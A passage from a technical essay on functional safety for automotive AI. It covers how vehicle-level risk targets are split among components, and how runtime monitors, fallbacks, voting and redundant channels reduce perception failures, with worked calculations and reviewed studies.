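The standards offer little help with turning vehicle safety targets into component requirements. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of object detection with lidar (laser-based distance measurement), notes that ISO 21448 uses "performance targets" for parts of a system without defining the term. None of the earlier work the study reviews examines whether a target met under one condition is also met under another.

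Testing 100 signs in every combination of conditions would take 172,800 signs, so designers must decide which conditions need their own limits. Heavy rain and low sun are obvious candidates because each can last a whole journey. If the model meets its requirements in only part of the input space, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to tell the developers of the encompassing system, who can then compensate with other sensors or exclude the conditions where the model falls short from the ODD. Hawkins's tests of the model in simulated haze produced a limit of this kind.

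### Dividing the requirements among components

Designers must allocate the requirements to components under Clause 10, and they can do so by applying Burton's contract of assumptions and guarantees to each component. The table shows one possible allocation for the sign detector.

| Component | What it may assume | What it must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | The camera delivers frames at a fixed rate and resolution | Every frame it passes on is within set limits for brightness and noise; it reports every frame it rejects |
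| Model | Frames are within those limits | Detection rate, false-detection rate and box overlap in each set of conditions |
| Post-processing | The model's errors stay within the stated rates and rarely persist over many frames | Position within 1.2 metres; a confirmed sign before the braking point |
| Object database and decision software | Confirmed signs meet the rate per sign | The database keeps a relevant stop sign until the car has responded |

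The last row belongs to the encompassing system, but the allocation is incomplete without it. Hawkins's database has limited capacity, so it must merge some objects and discard others. If it discards a stop sign on a crowded street, the car may drive past the sign without stopping, even though the detector worked correctly.

Pre-processing can help the model meet its requirement while making the whole system worse. Suppose it rejects 10% of frames and the model finds the sign in 96% of the rest. The model meets its 95% target, but the AI system detects the sign in only 86% of all frames. Designers therefore have to state whether rejected frames count as misses and limit how many the system may reject in a row, because low sun can spoil every frame for several seconds. Hawkins notes that a rejected image could trigger a safe response by the encompassing system, which would then need immediate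 notice of the rejection.

The position requirement also depends on more than the model. Hawkins's first two requirements apply to the machine-learning component, while the third refers to the AI system. This makes sense because the model outputs the corners of a box in pixels, and a later step has to convert them into metres using the camera's height and angle. If a mechanic replaces the camera and mounts it slightly askew, the system could misplace every sign even though the model's boxes are still correct.

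Components that each meet their requirements can still fail when combined. A new noise filter might keep every image within its required limits but blur the edges that the model uses to recognise distant signs. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore requires developers to test the integrated AI system as well as any components they can test separately.

### Where the vehicle-level number comes from

The whole calculation depends on the permissible number of missed signs, but Hawkins does not show how the safety analysis produces that number. Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for the same gap.

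ISO 21448 does provide a starting point. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how developers choose a benchmark, such as an established system, and use it to derive an acceptance criterion for a particular harm. Depending on the benchmark, they may use accident statistics or the criteria that similar systems already meet. Werling and colleagues' complaint is about the next step, turning a target for the whole vehicle into requirements for its parts.

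This step matters less when a driver is watching the road. In one of their examples, a lane-keeping system has a simple limit on steering force, which prevents swerves that no driver could correct. The driver can correct gentler drifts, so developers might accept one failure per 1,000 hours and check that rate in road tests. Once the driver may look away, the components that detect danger and respond to it must perform far better.

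BMW's framework begins with a comparison with human drivers. At each level of injury, the automated car must cause harm less often than they do, with a safety margin. If people cause ten deaths in a billion hours of driving, as in the paper's simplified example, the car's rate must be below 10⁻⁸ deaths an hour. Developers divide that budget among hazard scenarios. For a brief scenario, they calculate

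λᵢ = λₛ × p_b × p_c × pᵢ,

where λᵢ is the rate of injury, λₛ is how often the scenario occurs, p_b is the probability that the car behaves dangerously in it, p_c is the probability that this causes a collision, and pᵢ is the probability that the collision causes the injury.

One worked scenario is a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane. The car encounters this once every 50 hours, so λₛ is 0.02 per hour. If the car does not react, it always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. With a budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths an hour for this scenario,

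p_b = 10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The car may fail to react in at most one of two million such encounters. Developers could not test directly on the road whether the car meets that rate, so BMW's design shares the task among several sensors. If a redundant design still could not achieve the required rate, developers could change the product. In another example, they drop automatic lane changes because the sensors seem unlikely to make them safe enough.

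Applying the formula to stop signs shows how much the result depends on its inputs. Suppose the car meets five stop signs an hour, one in 100 missed signs leads to a collision, and one in 100 of those collisions is fatal. With the same budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths an hour, the car may miss only one sign in 500,000, which is 250 times stricter than the one in 2,000 assumed earlier. Both results rest on invented numbers, but a supplier given either one without its derivation could not tell whether it was reasonable.

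The framework also lets developers describe each component's weaknesses with *safety performance variables* instead of pass/fail percentages. These are random quantities that measure how far a component departs from its specified behaviour. For a sensor that tracks obstacles, the variable is the distance at which it locates the obstacle accurately enough. A fixed limit on this distance would count a slightly late detection as a failure, even if the car could still brake in time. Developers then simulate many drives to estimate how often these deviations would injure someone. If the total injury rate is too high, they improve the design or move part of the budget from one scenario to another.

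A comparable variable for stop signs would be the car's distance from each sign when the system confirms it. This would give one result per sign instead of one per frame, and designers could compare it directly with the braking distance.

BMW used the framework in gaining approval for a car that drives itself only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, a much simpler setting than streets with stop signs. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no method that can guarantee a complete list of hazard scenarios. The formula can also give misleading results when one factor, such as speed, affects several of the probabilities, so developers then need cautious estimates or narrower scenarios. Even so, the approach provides the reasoning that Hawkins leaves out. Other researchers have also proposed ways to derive targets for system elements, so it is mainly the standards that lack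 a method.

Abbaspour and colleagues instead start with requirements for a component and check them against vehicle risk later. Their hands-off driving feature must use several kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is inside its ODD. They turn this into nine measurable requirements. Some come from general properties such as robustness. For example, a GPS position error of 5 metres must reduce accuracy by less than 1%. Others address known weaknesses, for example by requiring a check of the camera's calibration every ten minutes. Developers then test the component, estimate the risk to the vehicle and compare it with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements and test again.

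This check can correct badly chosen numbers, such as those in Abbaspour and colleagues' example. One requirement calls for at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the component classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, so a 1% error rate would allow 1,800 mistakes, while the second limit allows only one. At 100 km/h, that is one mistake per 1,000 kilometres, so the driver and the rest of the car would have to prevent harm from at least 999 of every 1,000 mistakes. Abbaspour and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept and do not derive its numbers from accident data.

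### A planned standard with a numerical target

In September 2026, China announced its first international standard project on AI safety in cars, according to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a German-language report from the Chinese broadcaster CRI. Chinese and US experts jointly lead the project, and countries including Germany, France and Japan are represented. Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, said the standard should turn general principles into measurable criteria. Li gave a maximum failure rate for automated driving of one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which developers would have to divide among AI subsystems in different scenarios.

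If five subsystems share the target equally, each may fail once every 50,000 hours. With a 1% error rate, the stop-sign detector would produce 18 million false detections in that time, and the rest of the system would have to prevent all but one of them from causing a failure.

The CRI report gives neither a number for the planned standard nor its relation to the full ISO 8800 series that ISO is preparing. The German standards institute DIN lists two other ISO projects to write technical reports, both begun on 2 June 2026: *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

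Li did not define an incident. One per 10,000 hours would be a demanding target if an incident means any unnecessary braking, but if it means a death, the target would allow 10,000 times the human rate in BMW's example. A carmaker needs that definition before it can divide the target among the vehicle's components.

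## Monitors, output limits and fallback modes

A component that cannot reach its required failure rate through better training may still reach it with help from a simpler one. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, recommends an architecture that can tolerate failures over one that relies only on improving the AI. The usual structure works like this:

1. Sensors send data to the AI and to a monitor.
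2. The AI computes its output, such as a command to brake.
3. The monitor compares the data, the output or the AI's internal state with limits that engineers set and tested in advance.
4. If everything is within the limits, the output goes on to the brakes or the motor.
5. If not, the monitor blocks the output and a fallback takes over.

The monitor is easier to verify because it does much less, often in a few lines of conventional code.

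Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 lets designers pair the AI with a conventional back-up, restrict it to safe actions, or combine several models that vote. Egawa and Mariani present voting as the option when designers have neither a back-up nor known limits. According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 adapts these patterns to road vehicles. Its clause 10.5 gives about four pages of example measures, and Annex G also covers data unlike the training data and ways to estimate uncertainty.

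When a monitor itself uses machine learning, designers have to show that it is independent enough of the AI it checks. The monitor also needs its own AI safety requirements, because ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI used as a safety mechanism.

### What a monitor can take over from the AI

Designers can move a safety requirement from the AI to the monitor only if the monitor and its fallback can handle every dangerous failure mode in time. Skoglund and colleagues point out that if the monitor can't intervene in some failure modes, the two components share the responsibility and the AI keeps part of the requirement. "In time" means that

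time to detect + time to switch + time for the fallback to act < time until harm.

Suppose no battery cell may charge above 4.2 volts. A monitor that measures the voltage and can disconnect the charger enforces this limit no matter how wrong the AI's estimate of the charge is. Designers can therefore assign the whole requirement to the monitor, and the AI only has to be accurate enough to be useful.

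If a stop sign detector reports nothing, a simple monitor cannot tell whether the road has no sign or the detector missed one, because that would take another sign detector. The requirement on missed signs therefore stays almost entirely with the AI. The monitor can take over part of the requirement on false detections, since it can reject a sign that appears to be in the sky.

The benefit of a monitor depends on its *coverage*, the fraction of dangerous outputs that it detects. If the AI produces dangerous outputs at a rate λ, the monitor detects a fraction c of them, and the fallback prevents harm in a fraction f of the detected cases, the remaining rate is

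λ × (1 − c × f).

If a system produces one dangerous output per 1,000 hours and its monitor catches 99% of such outputs, a fallback that always works reduces the rate to one per 100,000 hours. If the fallback works only 99% of the time, the rate is about one per 50,000 hours.

A monitor's coverage, the share of dangerous outputs it detects, is hard to know in advance. Suppose a monitor detects 99% of the kinds of errors that developers thought to test, but one dangerous output in ten is of a kind they never considered and the monitor never catches. It then misses 10.9% of all dangerous outputs, which leaves one undetected dangerous output per 9,200 hours. Failures that affect the AI and the monitor together also reduce coverage.

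ISO 26262 uses a similar measure called *diagnostic coverage*. The standard requires independent safety mechanisms with sufficient coverage, and *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents a runtime monitor for AI as one of them. That is a reasonable way to fit a monitor into an existing safety process. However, the measure comes from hardware engineering, where engineers can test against lists of typical faults, and they have no comparable list of the ways a neural network can misinterpret a street scene.

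### Input checks

The simplest input checks look for bad data, as Hawkins's pre-processing step does. Other checks compare current conditions with the ODD. If the designers know how much haze the sign detector tolerates, the car can estimate the haze and stop relying on the detector above that limit.

*Out-of-distribution detection* looks for inputs unlike the training data, including kinds that nobody listed. Developers choose a way to score how unusual an input is, calculate the scores of the training data and set a threshold. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

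D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of measured values, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how much they vary and how they vary together. A motor's current and voltage might each be normal while their combination is very unusual. The Mahalanobis distance would reveal this, but separate limits on current and voltage would not.

Such checks can catch a failing sensor, a snow-covered lens or a kind of weather missing from the training data. They miss ordinary-looking inputs that the model gets wrong, such as a clearly lit stop sign next to a confusing advertisement. Attackers also exploit this weakness by making changes to an image that are too small to look unusual but can still mislead a neural network. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition warns that simple boundaries on inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, particularly when each input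 consists of many values. For example, a picture of a rainy night can have the same average brightness as one of a dry night.

Input checks also reject unfamiliar inputs that the model would have handled well. For example, the first snow of winter might trigger the check on every frame even if the detector still finds every sign.

### Plausibility checks on outputs

Output checks work whether or not the input was unusual, because they test only whether the result is plausible. For the sign detector, a monitor could reject a stop sign detected ten metres above the road, a bounding box too small for the sign's estimated distance, or a sign whose classification changes to a speed limit from one frame to the next. Where the correct output follows from physics, the monitor can calculate a rough estimate and compare the system's output with it.

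A monitor will not catch an error that looks plausible, such as mistaking an advertising board for a stop sign of the same size, height and colour. Signs that the perception system misses are even harder to catch, although the monitor can detect when a tracked sign disappears before the car reaches it. An up-to-date map of stop sign locations would also help.

A monitor that blocks false detections can also block correct ones. A stop sign held by a road worker is not on any map and may move between frames, so a monitor that checks for either might block it. Like rejected frames, blocked detections lower the system's detection rate, so designers may prefer the monitor to request another frame before deleting a detection.

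Some monitors use a measure of the model's own uncertainty, such as its confidence score. Developers can also measure how much outputs differ between several separately trained networks, or between repeated runs of one network with different parts switched off. Five runs per frame at 10 frames a second means 50 runs a second, which may be too many for a car's processor. Confidence scores need careful calibration. A confidence threshold cannot catch wrong answers given with high confidence, and the Bureau of Indian Standards edition warns that classifiers often "fail silently" in this way.

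### Fixed limits on actions

Designers can limit what the AI can do instead of deciding whether its output is correct. Engineers call this a *safety cage* or *safety envelope*. One example is BMW's limit on steering force, which works whatever caused the steering command.

Limits do not prevent harmful commands within the permitted range or failures to act, and they can block necessary actions. Suppose designers limit braking for a detected stop sign to 3 m/s², so that a false detection does not surprise the driver behind. At 50 km/h, a car that detects a real sign 25 metres away needs to brake at about 3.9 m/s² to stop in time. With the limit, it would pass the sign at about 24 km/h. If designers tighten the limits further, the AI can do little more than copy the limiter, which leaves little reason to use the AI.

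A limit on the current command may come too late for anything with momentum. For example, a rule that brakes when an obstacle is closer than 10 metres cannot help a car at 50 km/h, which needs 16 metres to stop even at 6 m/s². The monitor has to check whether the fallback could still prevent a collision. If d is the distance to the obstacle, v the car's speed, t the time the fallback needs to take over and a the braking it can achieve, the car can still stop as long as

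h = d − v × t − v²/(2a) ≥ 0.

With a takeover time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², h reaches zero about 20 metres from a stationary obstacle. The monitor leaves the AI in control until then and then switches to the fallback. The function h is a simple *barrier function*, which control engineers use to keep a system in states from which it can recover. Barrier functions tend to trigger the fallback early because they assume its capabilities are limited. In the example, a car that could brake harder than 6 m/s² could switch later.

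The monitor must get the distance from something other than the AI. A radar can measure the distance to a stopped lorry without recognising it, but it can't distinguish a stop sign from any other metal plate. This type of limit therefore suits collision avoidance much better than sign detection.

### Switching to a fallback

Once the monitor rejects an output, something else must control the machine. TR 5469 gives two possibilities, an alternative controller or a null action such as switching off the power. Cutting the power may suit a factory robot, but it would leave a car stranded in motorway traffic. The sign detector's fallback might be to slow down at every junction on the map, ask the driver to take over, or pull in at the next safe place.

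A fallback doesn't depend on knowing why the AI failed, so it can handle failures whose causes nobody identified. However, it acts only when a monitor detects a problem, and it can do only what its simpler design allows. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition adds that a safe state must still be reachable when the system switches to the fallback. Designers also have to decide when the AI may resume control, since a system that switches back and forth every few frames could be more dangerous than either controller alone.

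Flehmig and colleagues combine the back-up, supervision and redundancy patterns in their hydrogen system. People in the refuelling control room act as supervisors, and a separate monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs and unusual activity inside the model. If the monitor fails, the conventional emergency shutdown can still close the valves. Human supervision is reasonable here because the forecast is meant to give operators time to act, but it would be far less useful for a car two seconds from a junction.

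### False alarms and the cost of filtering them

A monitor that checks 10 frames a second and wrongly rejects only 0.1% of them still raises 36 false alarms an hour. If the AI produces one dangerous output per 1,000 hours, there will be 36,000 false alarms for every dangerous output.

These alarms can cause harm. If each one made the car brake suddenly, and one in 10,000 of those stops ended with another car hitting it, the monitor would cause a collision about every 280 hours, which is more often than the AI produced dangerous outputs.

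Designers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious frames. The table compares three rules for a monitor that detects 99% of bad frames, assuming its mistakes are independent from frame to frame.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms | Chance of catching an error that lasts three frames | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suspicious frame | 36 per hour | 99.9999% | None |
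| Two of the last three frames | One per 14 hours | 99.97% | 0.1 to 0.2 s |
| Three frames in a row | One per 28,000 hours | 97% | 0.2 s |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds. The strictest rule also misses all errors shorter than three frames and 3% of those that last three frames. Ignoring an error in a single frame may be acceptable for a sign detector, whose output the car combines over many frames, but not for a controller that acts on every output immediately.

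But false alarms, like missed signs, tend to cluster. If low sun causes all 36 of an hour's false alarms, they may occur in a row, as 3.6 seconds of continuous alarm. None of the three rules would filter this out, and the car would switch to its fallback about once an hour. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms on continuous drives, because a test on shuffled images cannot show how they cluster.

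### A battery estimator with a monitor

Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE used the monitor structure for their battery-charge estimator. Estimating the charge is hard because the battery's behaviour depends on its temperature, age and rate of use. The most severe hazard comes from an estimate that is too low, because the car may then keep charging a full battery. Overcharging can generate heat and, in extreme cases, lead to *thermal runaway*, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably and may release gas into the passenger compartment.

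The AI estimates the charge from voltage, current and temperature. In the proposed design, a conventional monitor uses voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to thermal runaway. The monitor handles only some of the possible failures, so the AI keeps part of the requirement. The researchers went through the standard safety measures for sensors in ISO 26262 and assigned each to the monitor or the AI. They left three concerns with the AI:

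- detecting frozen or oscillating signals during operation;
- detecting frozen signals and constant offsets by means of test patterns;
- responding properly to inputs outside their valid range.

They then tested how the AI reacts to faulty inputs. They used an existing recurrent neural network, which processes readings in sequence and makes one estimate from every 300. Its training data came from six discharge cycles of a lithium-ion cell, and the test used data recorded at 25°C. The researchers scaled each input to between 0 and 1 and stored it as a 64-bit number. In each experiment, they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle and compared the network's estimates with those from clean data. They did this for bits 3 to 64 of all three inputs, a total of 372 combinations.

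Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. The position of the bit also mattered a great deal, because bits 2 to 12 set a number's scale and the later bits add progressively finer detail. If bit 11 sticks at 1, a scaled voltage of 0.4 becomes 1.6, while 0.8 doesn't change because its bit 11 is already 1. That fault therefore affected the voltage results mainly below about 44% charge, when the scaled voltage had fallen below 0.5.

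A range check would catch the value of 1.6, because no scaled input should exceed 1. But if the same bit sticks at 0, a value of 0.8 becomes 0.2, which is wrong but still within range. The monitor would need to detect the sudden drop or compare the voltage with another measurement.

The size of an input error was a poor guide to its effect. When bits stuck at 0, temperature had the largest errors but the smallest effect on the estimates, so protecting only the most distorted input would have left out the inputs whose errors mattered more.

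Skoglund and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the estimator needs a monitor to detect such faults, but they left evaluation of the monitor for future work. They therefore give no coverage, false-alarm rate or reaction time to use in the calculations above. The design also relies on voltage, the input whose faults affected the AI's estimates most, so one faulty voltage sensor could cause errors in both the AI and the monitor if they share it. The tests covered only discharging, although the worst hazard arises during charging. The researchers also introduced the faults by altering scaled data in software, so the results don't show how often real sensor faults would have the same effects.

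### How well monitors perform in tests

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a task much like sign detection. A neural network had to find the runway in images of a landing approach. The researchers trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. It made a mistake in about 20% of the test images, partly because its boxes had to match the true ones closely to count as correct.

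The *ODD monitor* checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the limits for a normal approach. The *out-of-distribution monitor* measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values compared with the training data. The *model-scope monitor* checked the network's internal values for each runway the network reported, and rejected the detection if those values were unlike the ones from correct detections in training.

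The researchers report their figures as shares of all images. The table converts these figures into the share of wrong results each monitor rejected, the share of correct results it rejected, and the error rate among the images it accepted.

| Monitors in use | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
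| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| ODD and model-scope | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% of images at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Adding the out-of-distribution monitor to the other two caught more errors but did not make accepted results more trustworthy. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reject so many good results are not ready for safety-critical use.

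The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject conditions that the design does not cover, even when the network is right. The researchers also chose simple methods to illustrate the three approaches, so more sophisticated ones may do better. Still, 48% coverage is far below the 99% in the earlier calculation. It would reduce the rate of dangerous outputs only from one per 1,000 hours to one per 1,900 hours.

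In a second test, the researchers degraded the images with noise, fog, blur and excessive brightness, each at three strengths. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every error in noisy images, but even with mild noise it also rejected nearly every correct result. In medium fog it rejected 76% of the errors and 79% of the correct results. It was much less sensitive to one kind of blur meant to resemble frosted glass, rejecting only 16% of the errors at medium strength.

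The model-scope monitor did worst in strong noise, where it caught 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the correct results. This is probably because it examines only the runways that the network reports, so it has nothing to examine when the network misses one. A similar monitor on a stop-sign detector would be of little use against missed signs.

*Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) tests out-of-distribution detectors on a neural network that replaces a physical sensor in an electric motor. The network estimates the rotor's angle from currents and voltages, and the estimate must be within 3 degrees. Each reading has only a few values, which might make it easier to monitor than an image. The researchers disturbed the inputs, for example by adding noise, shifting the signals in time or adding a constant offset. They wanted the detectors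 to raise an alarm when the disturbances made the estimates too inaccurate, but not before.

None of the four detectors met this goal for every disturbance. The Mahalanobis distance worked best for time shifts and a histogram-based detector worked best for constant offsets, but neither was good enough. All four missed brief gaps and frozen readings, which was acceptable because the network tolerated them. These results may overstate how well the detectors would work in a car, because the researchers tuned the alarm threshold separately for each detector and type of disturbance, and a detector in a car can't know in advance which disturbance will occur.

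Scholz and colleagues therefore recommend adding other system-level checks, including simple ones for constant offsets. For instance, the three currents in many three-phase motors should add up to zero. If the system measures all three, an offset in one of them shows up in the sum, so the monitor can detect it without training data.

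## Redundant and diverse components

Designers can install a second sign detector, because only another sign detector can reveal that the first has missed a stop sign. A *channel* is a complete path from input to output for one function, and a system with several channels can still give the right answer when one is wrong. The benefit depends on whether the other channels fail at the same time. The table lists some options for the sign detector.

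| Second channel | Failures it can cover | Failures both channels may share |
|---|---|---|
| Same network on another processor | A broken chip or a flipped memory bit | Every sign the network doesn't recognise |
| Second camera with the same network | A dirty lens or a dead camera | Fog, darkness or a faded sign |
| Different network on the same image | A weakness peculiar to one network | A spoiled image or a gap in common training data |
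| Lidar that recognises the sign's shape | Glare and darkness | A branch in front of the sign |
| Conventional lookup of signs on a map | Anything that spoils the image | A temporary sign that the network also misses |

Identical copies of a model protect only against hardware faults, since they give the same answer to the same image. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) therefore suggests mixing technologies, such as a neural network, a decision tree and a set of rules, and sending their outputs to a common voter.

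### Combining the outputs

Suppose three channels make independent errors, each missing a sign in 5% of frames and reporting a false one in 1%. The voting rule then determines which type of error becomes rarer.

| Rule for reporting a sign | Missed signs | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 5% | 1% |
| Any of the three | 0.01% | 3% |
| At least two of the three | 0.7% | 0.03% |
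| All three | 14% | 0.0001% |

If the main danger is missing a sign, the cautious choice is to accept a detection from any of the three channels, but this triples the false detections. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both missed signs and false detections compared with a single channel, because one wrong channel can neither cause a reaction nor prevent one. BMW's framework uses this rule for emergency braking. Camera, lidar and radar channels each check the distance to obstacles, and the car brakes if at least two send a braking request.

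When a system has only two channels, a disagreement between them shows that something is wrong but not which channel to trust. A machine that is safe when switched off can stop when this happens. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that ISO 26262 is meant mainly for functions that are safe when switched off, whereas an automated car has to keep driving.

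When the outputs are numbers, the voter can average them or take the middle value. If three channels place a sign at 40, 41 and 70 metres, the average is about 50 metres and the middle value is 41. A single large error shifts the average but hardly affects the middle value. Werling and colleagues simulate BMW's system with a simplified model in which the voter triggers at the middle value of the three channels' distances.

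A system can also combine classifiers by averaging their confidence in each possible label, which is called *soft voting*. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) compares several rules for combining the outputs of three networks, using about 6,300 photographs of German traffic signs. It counts an error as severe if it could lead to a serious accident, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80. Its weighted rule gives less influence to networks that made more dangerous errors on a separate set of photographs.

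| Method | Accuracy | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 98.13% | 17 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 |
| Soft voting | 98.32% | 14 |
| Weighted soft voting | 98.40% | 11 |

The majority vote did slightly worse than the best network alone, because two weaker networks could outvote it. When all three disagreed, the vote used the weakest network's answer, which probably lowered accuracy further. Weighted soft voting did better than the best network, but running three networks gained only a modest improvement of about 17 more photographs classified correctly and six fewer severe errors.

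### Common causes and the correlation formula

A *common-cause failure* occurs when a single event or condition makes several channels fail together. Werling and colleagues give the example of a stationary object, which the radar and lidar software may both fail to separate from the background.

Let p be the probability that each of two channels fails on a given input, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 0 means that failures coincide only by chance, and a correlation of 1 means that the channels always fail together. The probability that both fail is

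P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the rate at which both channels would fail together if their failures were independent, and the second is the covariance of the two failures. If p is 1% and the failures are independent, both channels fail on 0.01% of inputs. If ρ is 0.1, both fail on about 0.11% of inputs, about eleven times as often.

Improving the channels makes the independence assumption even more misleading. If p falls to 0.1%, assuming independence gives one joint failure in a million inputs, but a correlation ρ of 0.1 gives about one in 10,000. Both channels fail together at a rate of at least ρp, so adding an equally good second channel cannot reduce the failure rate by more than a factor of 1/ρ, or tenfold in this example.

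Werling and colleagues use an example to show the advantage of independent sensors. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, three sensors miss zero, one and two people, so cautious estimates of their failure rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the failures are independent, two-out-of-three voting fails about 11 times in a million encounters. Supporting the same estimate by testing the combined system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

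But if each pair of sensors had a correlation of only 0.1, the formula, adapted to unequal failure rates, would give at least 280 failures in a million, 25 times as many as under independence. A thousand encounters with at most two misses per sensor could not rule out this correlation. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, then model the dependence.

### Estimating and reducing dependence

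Designers can estimate ρ by running all the channels on the same inputs and counting how often they fail together, but joint failures of good channels are rare. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test …?*, estimate that direct proof that a perception system is safer than human drivers would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent channels would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 would raise it to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as the original test, so the saving disappears unless designers have some other reason to believe that the channels fail independently.

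They can look for such a reason in the causes of failure. Suppose two channels never fail in dry weather and each miss 20% of signs in heavy rain, which falls 5% of the time. Each has an overall failure rate of 1%. Even if their misses during rain are independent, both channels fail in 4% of rainy encounters, or 0.2% of all encounters. Multiplying the overall rates gives 0.01%, which is 20 times too low. Designers who know about the rain can get the right answer by estimating the rates separately for wet and dry weather.

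BMW's method models the shared causes of sensor failures. Engineers vary conditions such as speed and rain on a test track to find out which ones affect each sensor, and they keep even a weak influence in the model if it affects several sensors. Their simulated drives then include all these influences, but the method leaves out any shared cause that nobody thought of. A simpler alternative, the *beta-factor model*, assumes that a fixed fraction of each channel's failures affects all channels. Werling and colleagues note that this fraction is hard to estimate when failures are rare.

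Several design choices can reduce dependence between redundant channels. In BMW's example, the sensors work on different physical principles, each channel is trained on separately collected data, and the training tools are checked for errors that could affect every channel. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) adds separate organisations, development processes and verification techniques. It also notes that research offers little practical advice on how to efficiently train learned channels to differ.

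### A warning from conventional software

*N-version programming* dates from 1978, long before neural networks became common. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a voter compares the results. The method relies on the assumption that programs developed independently will also fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and each version went through a million automated tests. According to Ganssle, a surprising number failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded that independence did not hold for the problem they had chosen. Such shared failures can occur even if programmers don't copy from each other, because some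 inputs are harder than others and people who misread the same difficult passage in a specification tend to make the same mistake.

The result covers one problem, and supporters of N-version programming disputed it. It shows that engineers cannot calculate the benefit of extra versions by multiplying failure rates, but not that extra versions are useless. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Gottschalk and colleagues' calculation leads to much the same conclusion for neural networks.

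N-version programming has recently attracted new interest because language models have made programs cheap to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But if the same language model writes every version, its tendencies become another common cause of failure.

### How often neural networks fail together

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between pairs of small neural networks that classified either handwritten letters or photographs of animals and vehicles. They varied the training data, the architecture and the method of setting the initial weights.

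| Training data | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both networks | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Different for each network | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference to the correlation between the networks' errors. Using different training data lowered the correlation, but those networks also made more errors individually. For letters, the formula gives a joint failure rate of about 6.5% for both the most similar and the most different pair. For photographs, it gives 22% for the most similar pair and 26% for the most different. A lower correlation is therefore not an improvement in itself, so designers should also compare joint failure rates.

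The correlation was close to 1 on the inputs where the networks were most confident. Some of these inputs may be ambiguous or wrongly labelled images. Still, such errors are especially hard for a voter to detect, because the networks agree and their confidence scores are high.

The researchers also tried to train networks to fail on different inputs by penalizing a network when it repeated the other's mistake. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but reduced the networks' average individual accuracy from 91% to 72%.

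Giving the networks different inputs helped more. Five networks that each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle had an average correlation of about 0.25. At least three of the five were right in 82% of cases, compared with the 90% expected if they were independent. Camera, lidar and radar differ from each other much more than these views do, so networks that use real sensors could have a lower correlation.

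*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) reports a test closer to the stop-sign detector. It used images from a driving simulator and combined either several cameras with one model or several models with one camera. For each combination, it measured how often at least one channel was right about an object and how often all were. False detections also count as objects, and a channel is right about a false detection if it doesn't report it. The last column contains rough estimates calculated from the paper's figures, assuming both channels in a pair have the same error rate.

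| Pair of channels | At least one right | Both right | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, two cameras 30 cm apart | 84.5% | 76.7% | 0.75 |
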